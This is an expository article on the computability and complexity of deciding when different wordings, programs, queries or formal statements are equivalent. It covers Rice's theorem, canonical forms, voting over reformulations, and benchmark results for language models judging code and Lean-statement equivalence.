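Their answers are always the same, because anyone x manages has x as a manager. Both are conjunctive queries, which join their conditions with "and" and don't use "or", "not" or "every". Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 how to compare such queries. Every answer to Q₁ is an answer to Q₂ exactly when one can replace the variables of Q₂ with variables of Q₁ so that x stays x and every condition of Q₂ becomes a condition of Q₁. Replacing z with x does this, since M(x, y) and M(z, y) both become M(x, y). No replacement is needed in the other direction because M(x, y) is already a condition of Q₂, so the queries are equivalent.

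We can see why such a mapping must exist by treating the variables of Q₁ as people and building a database whose only row is M(x, y). In this database, x is an answer to Q₁. If x is also an answer to Q₂, people in the database must fill the roles of Q₂'s y and z, and listing them gives the mapping. The question "Who manages somebody who manages somebody?" has no such mapping to Q₁. If the only row is "Ann manages Bob", Ann is an answer to Q₁ but not to this question.

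Deciding whether two conjunctive queries are equivalent is NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a graph's vertices with neighbours always different. This result assumes that duplicate answers are ignored, but many database systems keep duplicates unless the user asks them not to. In such a system, if Ann and Carol both manage Bob, Q₁ lists Ann once, while Q₂ lists her twice, once for each possible z. Surajit Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi showed in 1993 that when duplicates count, two conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they differ at most in their variable names and in the order and repetition of their conditions. Comparing them is then a form of graph isomorphism, which is probably easier than an NP-complete problem.

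If queries can also use "or", "not" and "every", no program can decide whether they are equivalent. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any Turing machine, one can write a logical sentence S that describes a complete run, from the starting tape through a correct move at each step to a halt. Some finite database makes S true exactly when the machine halts. The query "List everybody if S is true" is therefore equivalent to a query that never lists anybody, such as "List everybody who both manages and does not manage somebody", exactly when the machine never halts.

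### Programs, algebra and arithmetic

Two programs are usually said to be equivalent when they give the same output for every input, and run forever on the same inputs if they run forever on any. Henry Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that almost every question about such behaviour is undecidable. A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does with each input. "Prints 0 on every input" is behavioural, but "is less than 100 lines long" is not. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide a behavioural property unless all programs have it or none do. The proof uses a supposed decider for the property to solve the halting problem:

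1. Suppose a program D decides the property. Let L be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that L lacks the property. If L has it, use the opposite property, which one can decide by swapping D's answers.
2. Some program has the property. Pick one and call it Q.
3. Given any machine M and input w, write a new program P. On input x, P first runs M on w and ignores the result, then runs Q on x.
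4. If M halts on w, P goes on to do exactly what Q does, so P has the property. If M runs forever, P never reaches Q and behaves like L, so P lacks the property.
5. D therefore answers "yes" about P exactly when M halts on w. No program can decide that, so D does not exist.

Behaving like a fixed program Q is itself a behavioural property, so no program can determine which programs are equivalent to Q, even if Q always prints 0.

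Some equivalences in algebra are also undecidable, even though their definitions don't involve computers. A group is a structure whose elements one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Two sequences of turns are equivalent if they leave the cube in the same state, which a program can check by simulating them. One can also define a group by a list of letters and rules. Suppose the letters are a and b, with A and B undoing them, and the rule is ab = ba. Then abA becomes baA, which equals b because A undoes a. In the 1950s Pyotr Novikov and William Boone independently constructed finite lists of letters and rules for which no program can decide whether two strings are equivalent. Their rules imitate the steps of a Turing machine, so one can turn a particular string into another only if the machine halts.

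School formulas have the same problem once they go beyond polynomials. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide whether two expressions in x always have equal values, if the expressions can contain rational numbers, π, ln 2, addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Since sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is a whole number, such expressions can encode equations in whole numbers, and no program can determine which of these have a solution. Computer algebra systems can still confirm many identities, such as sin²x + (sin(x + π/2))² = 1.

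The same difficulty arises for provable equivalence under the usual axioms of whole-number arithmetic. A statement is provably equivalent to "0 = 0" exactly when the axioms prove it. If a machine halts, the steps of its finite run can be turned into a proof that it halts. If it never halts, no such proof exists, assuming the axioms prove no false statements of this kind. A program that decided provable equivalence could therefore decide whether any given machine halts.

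### Checking instead of deciding

Even when no program can decide whether two wordings are equivalent, someone may be able to supply evidence that a program can check. For the decidable relations in the table, "none known" means that nobody has found a kind of certificate that is short and quick to check for every pair. For the undecidable ones, "none" means that no kind of certificate, however long, covers every pair, though particular pairs may still have proofs.

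| What is compared | Certificate of equivalence | Certificate of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | equal products | unequal products |
| Polynomial formulas | none known | values that give different results |
| Graphs | a matching of vertices | none known |
| Propositional formulas | none known | one row of the truth table |
| Regular expressions | none known | a string, though it may be too long to be practical |
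| Conjunctive queries | a mapping in each direction | none known |
| General database queries | none | a database with different answers |
| Programs that always halt | none | an input with different outputs |
| Programs that may run forever | none | none |
| Strings in a group | a sequence of rewriting steps | none |
| Richardson's expressions | none | a value of x, computed to enough digits |
| Statements, by provability | a proof | none |

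An undecidable equivalence relation cannot have certificates for both equivalence and difference, since a program could decide it by searching for both kinds at once. Two conjunctive queries that differ always give different answers on some small database, but that database is not always an easy certificate to check. Confirming that a name is not among a query's answers may require trying every combination of values for the query's other variables.

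If programs may run forever, running two of them on an input where they differ may not prove that they differ. If one prints 5 and the other is still running after a year, the other may still print 5. The programs in the proof of Rice's theorem show that no other kind of certificate would work in every case. Let Q print 0 on every input. Then P is equivalent to L, and different from Q, exactly when M never halts on w. If every equivalence or every difference had a certificate that a program could check, "does not halt" would be semi-decidable, which it is not.

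There is another way to show that two graphs are not isomorphic. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised an interactive proof in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, who can run only polynomial-time programs, that graphs G and H differ:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks G or H accordingly.
2. The verifier relabels the vertices of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
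3. The prover replies with the graph that it came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts only if every reply is right.

If G and H are not isomorphic, the relabelled graph is isomorphic to only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, a random relabelling of G looks exactly like a random relabelling of H, so the prover can only guess and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. A record of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the replies in advance. Adi Shamir later showed that every problem in PSPACE, including comparing regular expressions, has an interactive proof.

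### Language models judging programs

Although program equivalence is undecidable, researchers can produce pairs of programs with a known answer by changing a program in ways that preserve or alter its behaviour. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs in six categories, half of them equivalent. One category came from a tool that searches for faster machine code and formally verifies that the new code gives the same output. The models were given a definition of equivalence for each category. One set of C programs had to have the same internal state at matching points of the run, while programs for graphics processors only had to produce the same mathematical output, ignoring rounding errors.

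OpenAI's o3-mini did best of 17 models, judging 78.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On the graphics programs, it recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The final version of the study, *EquiBench* (2025), covered 19 models and reported best scores of 63.8% and 76.2% in the two hardest categories. It found that models often relied on how similar the code looked.

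Later models do much better on small edits. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2025) introduced a test of simple changes to Python code, and the models of the time hardly beat programs that compare text. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, gave 500 pairs from the same test to OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, and it judged 97% correctly. But when Oza, Govil and colleagues applied random sequences of simple transformations to programs in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, models became significantly worse at judging equivalence.

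Sun and colleagues also tested o4-mini on programs that different people had written for the same programming contests in C++, Java and Python. Depending on the languages, it correctly classified 80–85% of the equivalent pairs and 83–93% of the non-equivalent pairs. It did worse as the contest problems became harder. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it labelled equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it labelled equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. In a further test of 900 pairs with three runs each, its verdict changed between runs on 18% of the pairs, so it failed even the weakest standard of invariance, which requires only the same answer to identical strings.

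These scores depend on uncertain labels. Sun and colleagues counted two programs as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as different if only one did. But passing a finite set of tests does not prove equivalence, and a program can fail for being too slow even if its answers are right. The researchers gave 81 of o4-mini's repeated errors to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and both newer models also got 24 of them wrong. o4-mini corrected nine of the 81 when told to reason step by step, and the researchers found problems with the labels for 17 of the other 72. Some of the errors that all three models shared may therefore have been correct answers.

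A related task is to judge whether a program has a given property. Rice's theorem implies that no program can always judge behavioural properties correctly, but the best models make few errors on short programs. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of programs that had the property and 92.0% of those that violated it. Four of the 14 models missed more than half the violations. In 44% of all missed violations, the model failed to identify the unusual input that causes the failure, and in 27% it identified the fault but then gave reasons to dismiss it.

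### Comparing formal statements

Mathematicians can write theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Language models now translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, a task called autoformalization. Lean can check the proof of a translated theorem, but not whether the translation means the same as the original. *ProofBridge* (2025) calls measuring this directly an unsolved challenge. It instead compares the model's translation with a trusted Lean version by looking for a proof that each implies the other.

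Such a test relies on provable equivalence, which treats all proved theorems as equivalent. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, note that it would accept "1 + 1 = 2" as a translation of Fermat's last theorem, since both now have proofs in Lean. They tested BEq+, a program that searches for proofs of the two implications, on 50 pairs of unrelated true statements, and it accepted 94–96% of them. A stronger search can wrongly accept more pairs. Among 2,236 pairs that people had labelled as different, BEq+ accepted 2 with its usual search and 16 when the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna helped search for proofs. LeanScorer, which uses a language model to grade the meaning of each part, accepted only 4% of the unrelated pairs but 42% of 50 pairs in which a small edit had changed the meaning, for example by restricting a theorem about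 all groups to commutative ones.

Yu and colleagues propose a finer standard. Two statements with assumptions are equivalent only if their assumptions are provably equivalent and their conclusions are too, with the same matching of variables throughout. Under this standard, "if p then q" and "if not q then not p" are generally different statements, even though their truth tables match. The researchers' program reports equivalence or difference only when it has a certificate, and otherwise reports "inconclusive". It accepted none of the 100 unrelated or edited pairs, but it also rejected about 32% of 787 pairs that the researchers considered faithful to each other.

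In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the steps a proof may use. The proof must turn each statement into the other through logical rearrangement, changes of variables, certain kinds of weakening, and rewriting with equations or "if and only if" theorems from Lean's library. They had GPT 5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, write proofs for 104 pairs they had judged not equivalent. When asked only for a proof that Lean would accept, the model proved both directions for 43 pairs with one prompt and 45 with another. A program that checked each step accepted none of the 104 pairs, and with the best prompt it accepted 81.1% of 407 equivalent pairs.

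The perfect score on the 104 pairs is less impressive than it looks. All of them originally had the label "equivalent", and the researchers reconsidered 88 of them because their own programs had not accepted both directions. A separate test on 50 pairs they built to be different is more convincing. Their own search program, which uses no language model, accepted none, while BEq+ accepted 44.

Both teams disagreed with many of the human labels in the ProofNetVerif benchmark. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues changed 102 of 471 "equivalent" labels in its test portion, and Yu and colleagues disputed 340 of 1,127 across the whole benchmark. In one disputed pair, one statement is about odd natural numbers and the other states the same fact about odd integers. Notation can also mislead a reader. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes a warning to automated judges that subtraction of natural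 numbers in Lean stops at 0. The formula n − 1 + 1 = n looks true for every natural number, but in Lean it is false when n is 0.

### Questions in ordinary language

There is no generally accepted formal definition of when two English questions are the same, so no theorem can establish whether a program could recognise every case. The undecidability results apply only where English contains something with an exact meaning, such as the code attached to the question "What does this program do?" If two such questions count as the same whenever their code behaves identically, no program can recognise every equivalent pair, because it would then decide program equivalence, which is undecidable. A stricter standard, such as requiring the code to be the same apart from its layout, avoids this problem.

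Like the halting theorem, these results concern infinitely many cases at once, so they don't show that everyday paraphrases are hard to recognise. For example, they have no bearing on whether a program can match "What is the capital of France?" with "Which city is France's capital?". They also apply equally to any step-by-step method that a person might follow, so they don't show that people can do better than computers.

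Without a definition, nobody can prove a general paraphrase checker correct. Researchers can only measure how often it agrees with people, who may disagree about what a sentence means. Even a short mathematical phrase can be made precise in several ways. As Yu and colleagues point out, "f is a constant function" could mean that all values of f agree, or that there is one value that f always takes. A function with no inputs and no possible outputs automatically satisfies the first condition but fails the second.

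A counterexample to the equivalence of two ordinary-language questions is a situation in which their correct answers differ. "Did every student pass?" and "Did no student fail?" seem equivalent, but if a student misses the exam, the answer to the first is no, while the answer to the second may still be yes. However, a teacher who uses "student" to mean only those who took the exam would reject this counterexample, and a school that records an absence as a fail would answer no to both questions.

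## Answering invariantly without comparing wordings

A program that answers questions has to give equivalent wordings the same answer, but it receives one wording at a time and never has to report whether two are equivalent. Several methods guarantee the same answer by construction, and some work even where no program can decide equivalence. For provable equivalence in arithmetic, however, a program that always halts can be invariant only by giving every sentence the same answer.

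### Converting to a canonical form

The most direct method is to rewrite each wording in a standard form and answer that. For example, a program can reduce fractions to lowest terms, so 84/126 and 20/30 both become 2/3. If the order of a list doesn't matter, the program can sort it.

Sorting matters even for simple addition. Computers usually store numbers such as 0.1 only approximately, and the rounding errors depend on the order of addition. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.6. A program that first sorts the list from smallest to largest gives the same total for every order, although that total, 0.6000000000000001, is slightly wrong.

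A canonical form is a function c that picks one member of each class:

x ~ c(x) for every x, and if x ~ y then c(x) = c(y).

If a program converts x to c(x) and computes its answers only from c(x), those answers are invariant. This method can reproduce the answers of any invariant program f, because f(x) = f(c(x)).

A program can compute a canonical form exactly when the equivalence relation is decidable. Suppose first that a program computes a canonical form c. It can then decide whether x ~ y by comparing the strings c(x) and c(y). If they match, x ~ c(x) = c(y) ~ y. If they differ, x and y are not equivalent.

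If a program can decide whether two wordings are equivalent, a computer can test strings for equivalence with x, shorter ones first and alphabetically within each length, until one passes. Call that string c(x). The search always ends because x itself is among the strings, and equivalent wordings have the same c(x).

So no program can compute a canonical form for computer programs that behave alike, or for strings in the groups of Novikov and Boone. In those groups, a program can confirm that an earlier string is equivalent to x by finding rewriting steps that turn one into the other. It will eventually find the first equivalent string, but it has no general way to confirm that this string is the first.

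### When a canonical form takes too long

The search through all earlier strings is impractical, since a wording of 100 binary digits has more than 10³⁰ strings before it. Blass and Gurevich's *Equivalence Relations, Invariants, and Normal Forms* (1984) examines when a program can do better. It distinguishes four problems, which the table lists from easiest to hardest. The table's examples come from Fortnow and Grochow's *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited* (2009), and "fast" means in polynomial time.

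| Problem | What the program must return | Example with a fast solution |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | whether x ~ y, given x and y | truth tables that match after reordering or negating the inputs |
| Complete invariant | a value that is the same for x and y exactly when x ~ y | graphs that are cospectral |
| Canonical form | a member of x's class, the same one for the whole class | sets of card shuffles that can produce the same arrangements |
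| First member | the first string in x's class | lists of the same numbers in different orders |

Solving any of these problems also solves the ones above it. If time doesn't matter, a solution to recognition also solves all the others, using the search described earlier.

Two graphs with equally many vertices are cospectral if they have the same number of closed walks of every length, where a closed walk follows edges back to its starting vertex. A program can quickly compute a graph's characteristic polynomial, which is the same for two graphs exactly when they are cospectral. For instance, a star with four arms and a square with a separate fifth vertex both have the polynomial x⁵ − 4x³. To get a canonical form, a program would have to construct one particular graph with the given polynomial. When Fortnow and Grochow wrote, nobody knew a fast way to do this, or a fast complete invariant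 for the truth tables in the top row.

Fortnow and Grochow give evidence that no general recipe turns fast complete invariants into fast canonical forms. Let N be a large odd number with at least two different prime factors, and call x and y equivalent if x² and y² leave the same remainder when divided by N. This remainder is a fast complete invariant. A fast canonical form would make it possible to factor N, as the case N = 91 shows:

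1. The numbers 3, 10, 81 and 88 are equivalent, because their squares all leave the remainder 9. A canonical form must send all four to the same one, say 3.
2. Pick a number at random. If it is 10, the canonical form returns 3. The difference is 7, which is a factor of 91.
3. If the number is 81, the difference is 78, which shares the factor 13 with 91. If it is 3 or 88, the attempt fails, so pick again.

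The canonical form returns the same number whichever of the four it receives, so at least half of all picks succeed. The same method would quickly factor numbers with thousands of digits, which nobody knows how to do on an ordinary computer.

It would be even more surprising if every relation with a fast equivalence test had a fast canonical form. Suppose a lock opens with at most one code, a string of 0s and 1s. Call two strings of the same length as the code equivalent if they are identical or if writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match produces the code. If the code is 0110, then 1010 and 1100 are equivalent. Anyone with access to the lock can quickly test two strings by trying the code they produce. If the lock has a code, each class contains two strings, and a canonical form sends both to the same one. Given a random string, it would return the other string in the class half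 the time, and comparing the two would reveal the code. Fortnow and Grochow use this idea, together with another result, to prove that fast canonical forms for all such relations would give fast randomised programs for every problem in NP.

These results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and Blass and Gurevich explain why such assumptions are difficult to avoid. If P = NP, a program that can test equivalence quickly can also find the first member of a class quickly, by repeatedly checking whether the class has a member earlier than a given string. For relations with a fast equivalence test, proving that any of the four problems is harder than the one before it would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

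If programs can learn about an equivalence relation only by looking up pairs of strings, then for some relations no polynomial-time program computes a complete invariant, a value that two strings share exactly when they are equivalent. To prove this, start with a relation in which every string is equivalent only to itself, and run a polynomial-time program on all strings of some large length n. If two strings receive the same value, the program fails. Otherwise, choose x and y such that neither run looked up the pair. Such a pair exists because there are 2ⁿ strings and each run has time for far fewer lookups. Now make x and y equivalent. Both runs go as before and give different values, so the program fails. Repeating this for each program at greater lengths produces a relation on which every such program fails. The proof does not cover programs written for a particular relation that also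 use its definition, as sorting does.

Any fast complete invariant for graphs can be turned into a fast canonical form, which is not guaranteed for equivalence relations in general. Köbler and Verbitsky credit the proof to Gurevich in *From Invariants to Canonization in Parallel*. Nobody has found a fast complete invariant or a fast canonical form for all graphs.

### Answering from a shared feature

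A program can also be invariant without a canonical form. Suppose h(x) is a feature that all equivalent wordings share, so that h(x) = h(y) whenever x ~ y. Any program that bases its answer on h(x) alone is invariant. Wordings that are not equivalent may also share it, so h need not be a complete invariant.

A program can give equivalent propositional formulas the same answer without comparing them. For example, it can set every variable in a formula to true and work out whether the whole formula is true. Equivalent formulas agree in every row of the truth table, so they get the same answer. The answer is not the same for every formula, since "p or q" gives "true" and "not p" gives "false". The calculation takes time roughly proportional to the formula's length, whereas nobody knows a fast way to check whether two formulas are equivalent.

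The feature is much less help in determining whether a formula is a tautology (true in every row). A result of "false" shows that the formula is not a tautology, but "true" doesn't settle the question, because both "p or not p", which is a tautology, and "p", which isn't, can give that result. Checking a fixed list of a million rows is still fast and invariant, but a formula with 100 statements has about 10³⁰ rows. Whatever the list, some formula is false only in a row outside it.

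Some undecidable relations also have useful features that all equivalent items share. For example, we can add a new letter c and its inverse C to one of Novikov and Boone's groups, with neither letter appearing in the original rules. Equivalence is still undecidable, but the number of c's minus the number of C's is the same for all equivalent strings, because a rewriting step can only insert or delete a c and a C together. Similarly, if two programs always halt and behave alike on every input, they give the same output on the input 0. Running a program gives this output, even though no general method can decide whether two such programs are equivalent.

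This feature is unavailable if programs may run forever, because a run on the input 0 may never end. Rice's theorem implies that any method that always gives an answer, and gives the same answer for programs that behave alike, must give the same answer for every program. If it gave, say, 5 for some programs and something else for others, then "the method's answer is 5" would be a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. The method would decide that property, which the theorem rules out.

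### Voting over random reformulations

Voting can make a program invariant even if its answers depend on the wording. Let f be the original program. Given a wording x, generate random reformulations of it, run f on each and return the most common answer. Write D(x) for the probability distribution of the reformulations, and V(x) for the answer that f is most likely to give to one of them, with a fixed rule for ties. V depends on x only through D(x), so:

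if D(x) = D(y) whenever x ~ y, then V(x) = V(y) whenever x ~ y.

Random relabelling of a graph's vertices meets the condition because, as in the interactive proof described earlier, random relabellings of two isomorphic graphs have exactly the same distribution. If a program guesses, for instance, whether three colours are enough for a graph, voting over its answers for random relabellings would give an invariant version. Relabelling is fast, even though no fast method for computing a canonical form for graphs is known.

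A real program can try only a limited number of reformulations, so it may miss the most likely answer. Suppose f answers "yes" to 60% of all reformulations and "no" to the rest. A vote over 101 independent reformulations gives "yes" about 98% of the time, so two equivalent wordings get different results about 4% of the time. With 1,001 reformulations, the chance that the vote gives "no" is below one in a billion. But if f is evenly split, the vote is equally likely to give either answer, however many reformulations the program tries.

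If f is right on most reformulations of every question, the vote is also right on every wording. But if f is wrong on most reformulations of a question, the vote is wrong on nearly all of them, including those f got right.

The proof fails if the reformulations stay close to the original wording. Three small random edits to x and three to y can produce quite different collections of wordings, even when x ~ y. Voting over a language model's paraphrases has the same weakness, because the paraphrases depend on the wording the model receives.

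Random choices do not help with undecidable relations. Suppose a sampler returns a reformulation of whatever wording it receives, halts with probability 1, and has the same distribution for all equivalent wordings. Then the following method decides whether x ~ y:

1. Run the sampler on x, using coin tosses for its random choices, until it returns some string z. If this took k tosses, the sampler returns z from x with a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ.
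2. Run the sampler on y with every possible sequence of tosses, side by side. Stop when the sequences that have produced a result have a total probability above 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
3. If z is among the results, then x ~ z and z ~ y, so x ~ y. If not, the sampler returns z from y with a probability below 1/2ᵏ, so the two distributions differ and x and y are not equivalent.

A sampler of this kind therefore exists only for decidable relations, just like a canonical form, although it may be much faster.

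### Correcting errors with other questions

Taking a vote among a program's answers to different wordings of a question cannot correct the program if it gets every wording wrong. For some mathematical functions, a program can instead work out the answer from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this method in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993), and Warmbrand explains it using remainders in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003).

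Suppose a program P is meant to find the remainder when a number from 0 to 7,167 is divided by 7, and that it is wrong for at most a fifth of these numbers. The range contains 7,168 numbers, which is a multiple of 7. To find the remainder of 100:

1. Pick a number from the range at random, say 5,000.
2. Subtract it from 100, which gives −4,900. Since this is negative, add 7,168 to get 2,268. Adding a multiple of 7 leaves the remainder unchanged.
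3. Run P on 5,000 and 2,268. If it is right about both, it returns 2 and 0.
4. Add the two remainders, and subtract 7 if the total is 7 or more. The result is 2, which is the remainder of 100.
5. Repeat with new random numbers and return the most common result.

The numbers in steps 1 and 2 are each equally likely to be any number in the range, so P gets each one wrong with probability at most 1/5 and both right with probability at least 3/5. This is true even if P always gives the wrong remainder for 100. The chance of a wrong final answer shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

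The method also makes the chance of each final answer the same however the number is worded, as long as it can read the number well enough to do the subtraction. Whether someone writes "100", "a hundred" or "4 × 25", P receives only the two random numbers, in ordinary digits.

Warmbrand describes a similar method for multiplying x by y and finding the remainder. It splits both numbers at random and runs the program on four products. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four results are right at least three-quarters of the time. Reducing the chance of a wrong final answer to one in a million takes 166 rounds, or 664 runs of the program.

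All of this assumes that P is right on most inputs. One can test this without knowing any correct remainders, by checking whether P's answers to different questions are consistent with each other. The first test checks, for two random numbers, that the remainder P gives for their sum matches the sum of the remainders it gives for each. A program that always returns 0 passes this test, because 0 + 0 = 0. But it always fails a second test, which checks that the answer goes up by 1, or from 6 back to 0, when the number goes up by 1.

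Functions that one can compute in this way are called random self-reducible. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, require that a program can recover the answer from randomly chosen questions, each of which has a distribution that depends only on the length of the original. Polynomials are an important example. If f is a polynomial of degree 2 and r is any number, then

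f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

In arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 3, picking r at random makes each of the three inputs on the right equally likely to be any value. A program that is wrong on at most a ninth of inputs therefore gets all three right at least two-thirds of the time. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 random inputs.

The permanent of an n × n table of numbers is the sum of all products of n entries, one from each row and each column, so it is a polynomial of degree n in the entries. A program that computed permanents correctly for nearly all tables could therefore be used to compute them for every table. Such a program would be remarkable, because computing permanents is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP.

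This method probably cannot handle NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a formula can ever be true. Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove that if any such problem had a random self-reduction that chose all its questions in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would stop growing at its third level. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems that starts with P and NP, and most theorists believe it never stops growing.

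### When only a constant answer is possible

Undecidability alone does not rule out a useful invariant program, as the group with the extra letter c shows. Provable equivalence in arithmetic is harder to deal with. Take any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that includes Robinson arithmetic, a few basic axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. Two sentences are equivalent if the axioms prove that one is true if and only if the other is. Then:

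If a program halts with an answer on every sentence and gives equivalent sentences the same answer, then it gives every sentence the same answer.

To see why, suppose that f gives different answers to two sentences A and B. For any sentence S, form the sentence

T(S) = "(S and A) or (not-S and B)".

If the axioms prove S, they also prove that T(S) is equivalent to A, so f(T(S)) = f(A). If they refute S (prove not-S), then T(S) is equivalent to B, so f(T(S)) = f(B). We can therefore build a program that, on any sentence S, runs f on T(S) and outputs "yes" if the answer is f(A) and "no" otherwise. This program always halts, and it outputs "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. No program can do this, so no such A and B exist.

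The last step requires more than the undecidability of provability, because the new program may give either answer to sentences that are neither provable nor refutable. Two sets with no members in common are called recursively inseparable if no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every member of one and "no" to every member of the other, even if it may give either answer to everything else.

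A variation on the halting theorem gives a pair of such sets. Let Z be the set of numbers n for which machine Mₙ, started on n, halts and prints 0, and let W be the set for which it halts and prints 1. Suppose a program always halts and prints 0 or 1, with 1 for every number in Z and 0 for every number in W. The program is some machine M_d. If it prints 0 when started on d, then d is in Z, so it should have printed 1. If it prints 1, then d is in W, so it should have printed 0. Both cases are contradictions, so no such program exists.

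To carry this over to arithmetic, use whole numbers as codes for complete runs of machines. For each n, let Sₙ be the following sentence:

"Some number codes a run of Mₙ on n that prints 0, and no smaller number codes one that prints 1."

If n is in Z, some number m codes the run. We can use the axioms to check m and every smaller number, and so prove Sₙ. If n is in W, some number m codes a run that prints 1. The axioms prove that no number up to m codes a run that prints 0, and any larger number fails the second half of Sₙ because m is smaller, so the axioms refute Sₙ. A program that separated provable from refutable sentences would therefore also separate Z from W, which is impossible.

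The argument does not require f to answer correctly. It also uses invariance only for sentences equivalent to A or to B, so f may be inconsistent on all other sentences. *On the relation provable equivalence and on partitions in effectively inseparable sets* (Bernardi, 1981) proves the stronger result that any two different classes of provably equivalent sentences are effectively inseparable. This means a mechanical method can take any attempt to separate the two classes and find a sentence on which that attempt fails. *Effective inseparability and its applications* (Sorbi, 2021) reviews later work on such relations. One can translate every semi-decidable equivalence relation into provable equivalence, so that two strings are equivalent exactly when their translations are provably equivalent. Equality of strings in Novikov and Boone's groups is one example.

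### A version of Rice's theorem for theories

The result partly resembles Rice's theorem, with sentences in place of programs and provable equivalence in place of identical behaviour. In 2008 Igor Carboni Oliveira and Walter Carnielli published a proof that every non-trivial property of theories is undecidable. A theory here is everything that follows from a set of axioms, and a property is non-trivial if some theories have it and others don't. Zach (2008) replied to an early announcement of the result in *A generalization of Rice's theorem for logical theories*, saying that the undecidable question must be about a representation of the theory, such as a list of axioms. In the terms used here, the list is the wording, and two lists are equivalent if the same things follow from them.

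The theorem is false. *Erratum to "The Ricean Objection"* (Oliveira and Carnielli, 2009) credits Stewart Shapiro with finding the mistake and Hirofumi Yoshikawa with finding a counterexample. The question in the counterexample is whether a given list of axioms follows from the sentence "for all x and y, x = y", which means that only one thing exists. A program can decide this by checking whether the axioms are true in every world that contains one object. Two lists with the same consequences always get the same answer, and the answer is yes for some lists and no for others.

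The counterexample uses a shared feature, whether a sentence is true in a world with one object, which is like checking one row of a truth table. This works when equivalence depends only on pure logic, but fails when it also depends on the axioms of arithmetic. "0 = 1" and "0 ≠ 0" are provably equivalent in arithmetic, but in a world with one object the first is true and the second is false. The corrected theorem is that every non-trivial property that respects provable equivalence in Robinson arithmetic is undecidable. This is the constant-answer theorem for programs that answer yes or no.

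Yoshikawa and Yokoyama (2011), in *Rice の定理のアナロジーについて* ("On an analogue of Rice's theorem"), proved that a consistent set of axioms allows a non-constant answer if and only if adding further axioms can make provability decidable while keeping the set consistent. Given such additions, a program can decide whether a sentence follows from the enlarged set, and equivalent sentences always get the same answer. For the converse, they use a non-constant invariant program to go through all sentences one at a time, adding either the sentence or its negation without creating a contradiction. Adding the axiom that only one thing exists makes provability decidable for pure logic, but no consistent addition does so for arithmetic.

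### Giving up one of the assumptions

The constant-answer theorem assumes that the program always halts, that provable equivalence covers all arithmetic sentences, and that invariance has no exceptions. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes other answers possible.

A program that need not halt can search for a proof of S and a proof of not-S side by side, and output "yes" if it finds the first or "no" if it finds the second. If it answers one wording, it gives the same answer to every equivalent wording, because a sentence equivalent to a provable one is itself provable. It runs forever on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. No program can output "I don't know" for exactly these sentences instead, because it would always halt and would be invariant and non-constant, which the theorem rules out. A time limit would also make the program always halt, but it would no longer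 be invariant, because it would output "I don't know" for some provable sentences with very long proofs and "yes" for "0 = 0", which is equivalent to all of them.

Counting fewer wordings as equivalent can allow a program to halt on every wording and still be invariant. If only the equivalences of pure logic count, the program can check whether a sentence is true in a world with one object. Its answers will not all be the same, but they won't be very informative, because every equation is true in that world, including "2 + 2 = 5". Restricting the questions can work better. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a program can decide the truth of any sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Its answers are both correct and invariant.

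A program can halt on every sentence and distinguish A from B if it sometimes breaks invariance, but it must do so on infinitely many sentences. If it gave one answer to all but finitely many sentences equivalent to A, and another to all but finitely many equivalent to B, a table could correct the exceptions, and the corrected program would contradict the theorem. Making random choices doesn't avoid this. If a randomised program always halted and gave every sentence in a class the same answer with a probability above two-thirds, an ordinary program could find that answer by trying every sequence of coin tosses. But the theorem doesn't limit how rare the exceptions can be among sentences that people write. A program that searches for a proof for an hour, then says "no" if it has found none, breaks invariance only when it fails to find a proof of a provable sentence in that time.

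## What saying "I don't know" achieves

Bastounis and colleagues give the name "consistent reasoning paradox" to a theorem in several parts. It includes the result that, for some problems, no program that always answers can be correct on every wording. A program that may also reply "I don't know" can avoid mistakes by giving that reply to everything, so it should be judged by how much it can answer without ever being wrong.

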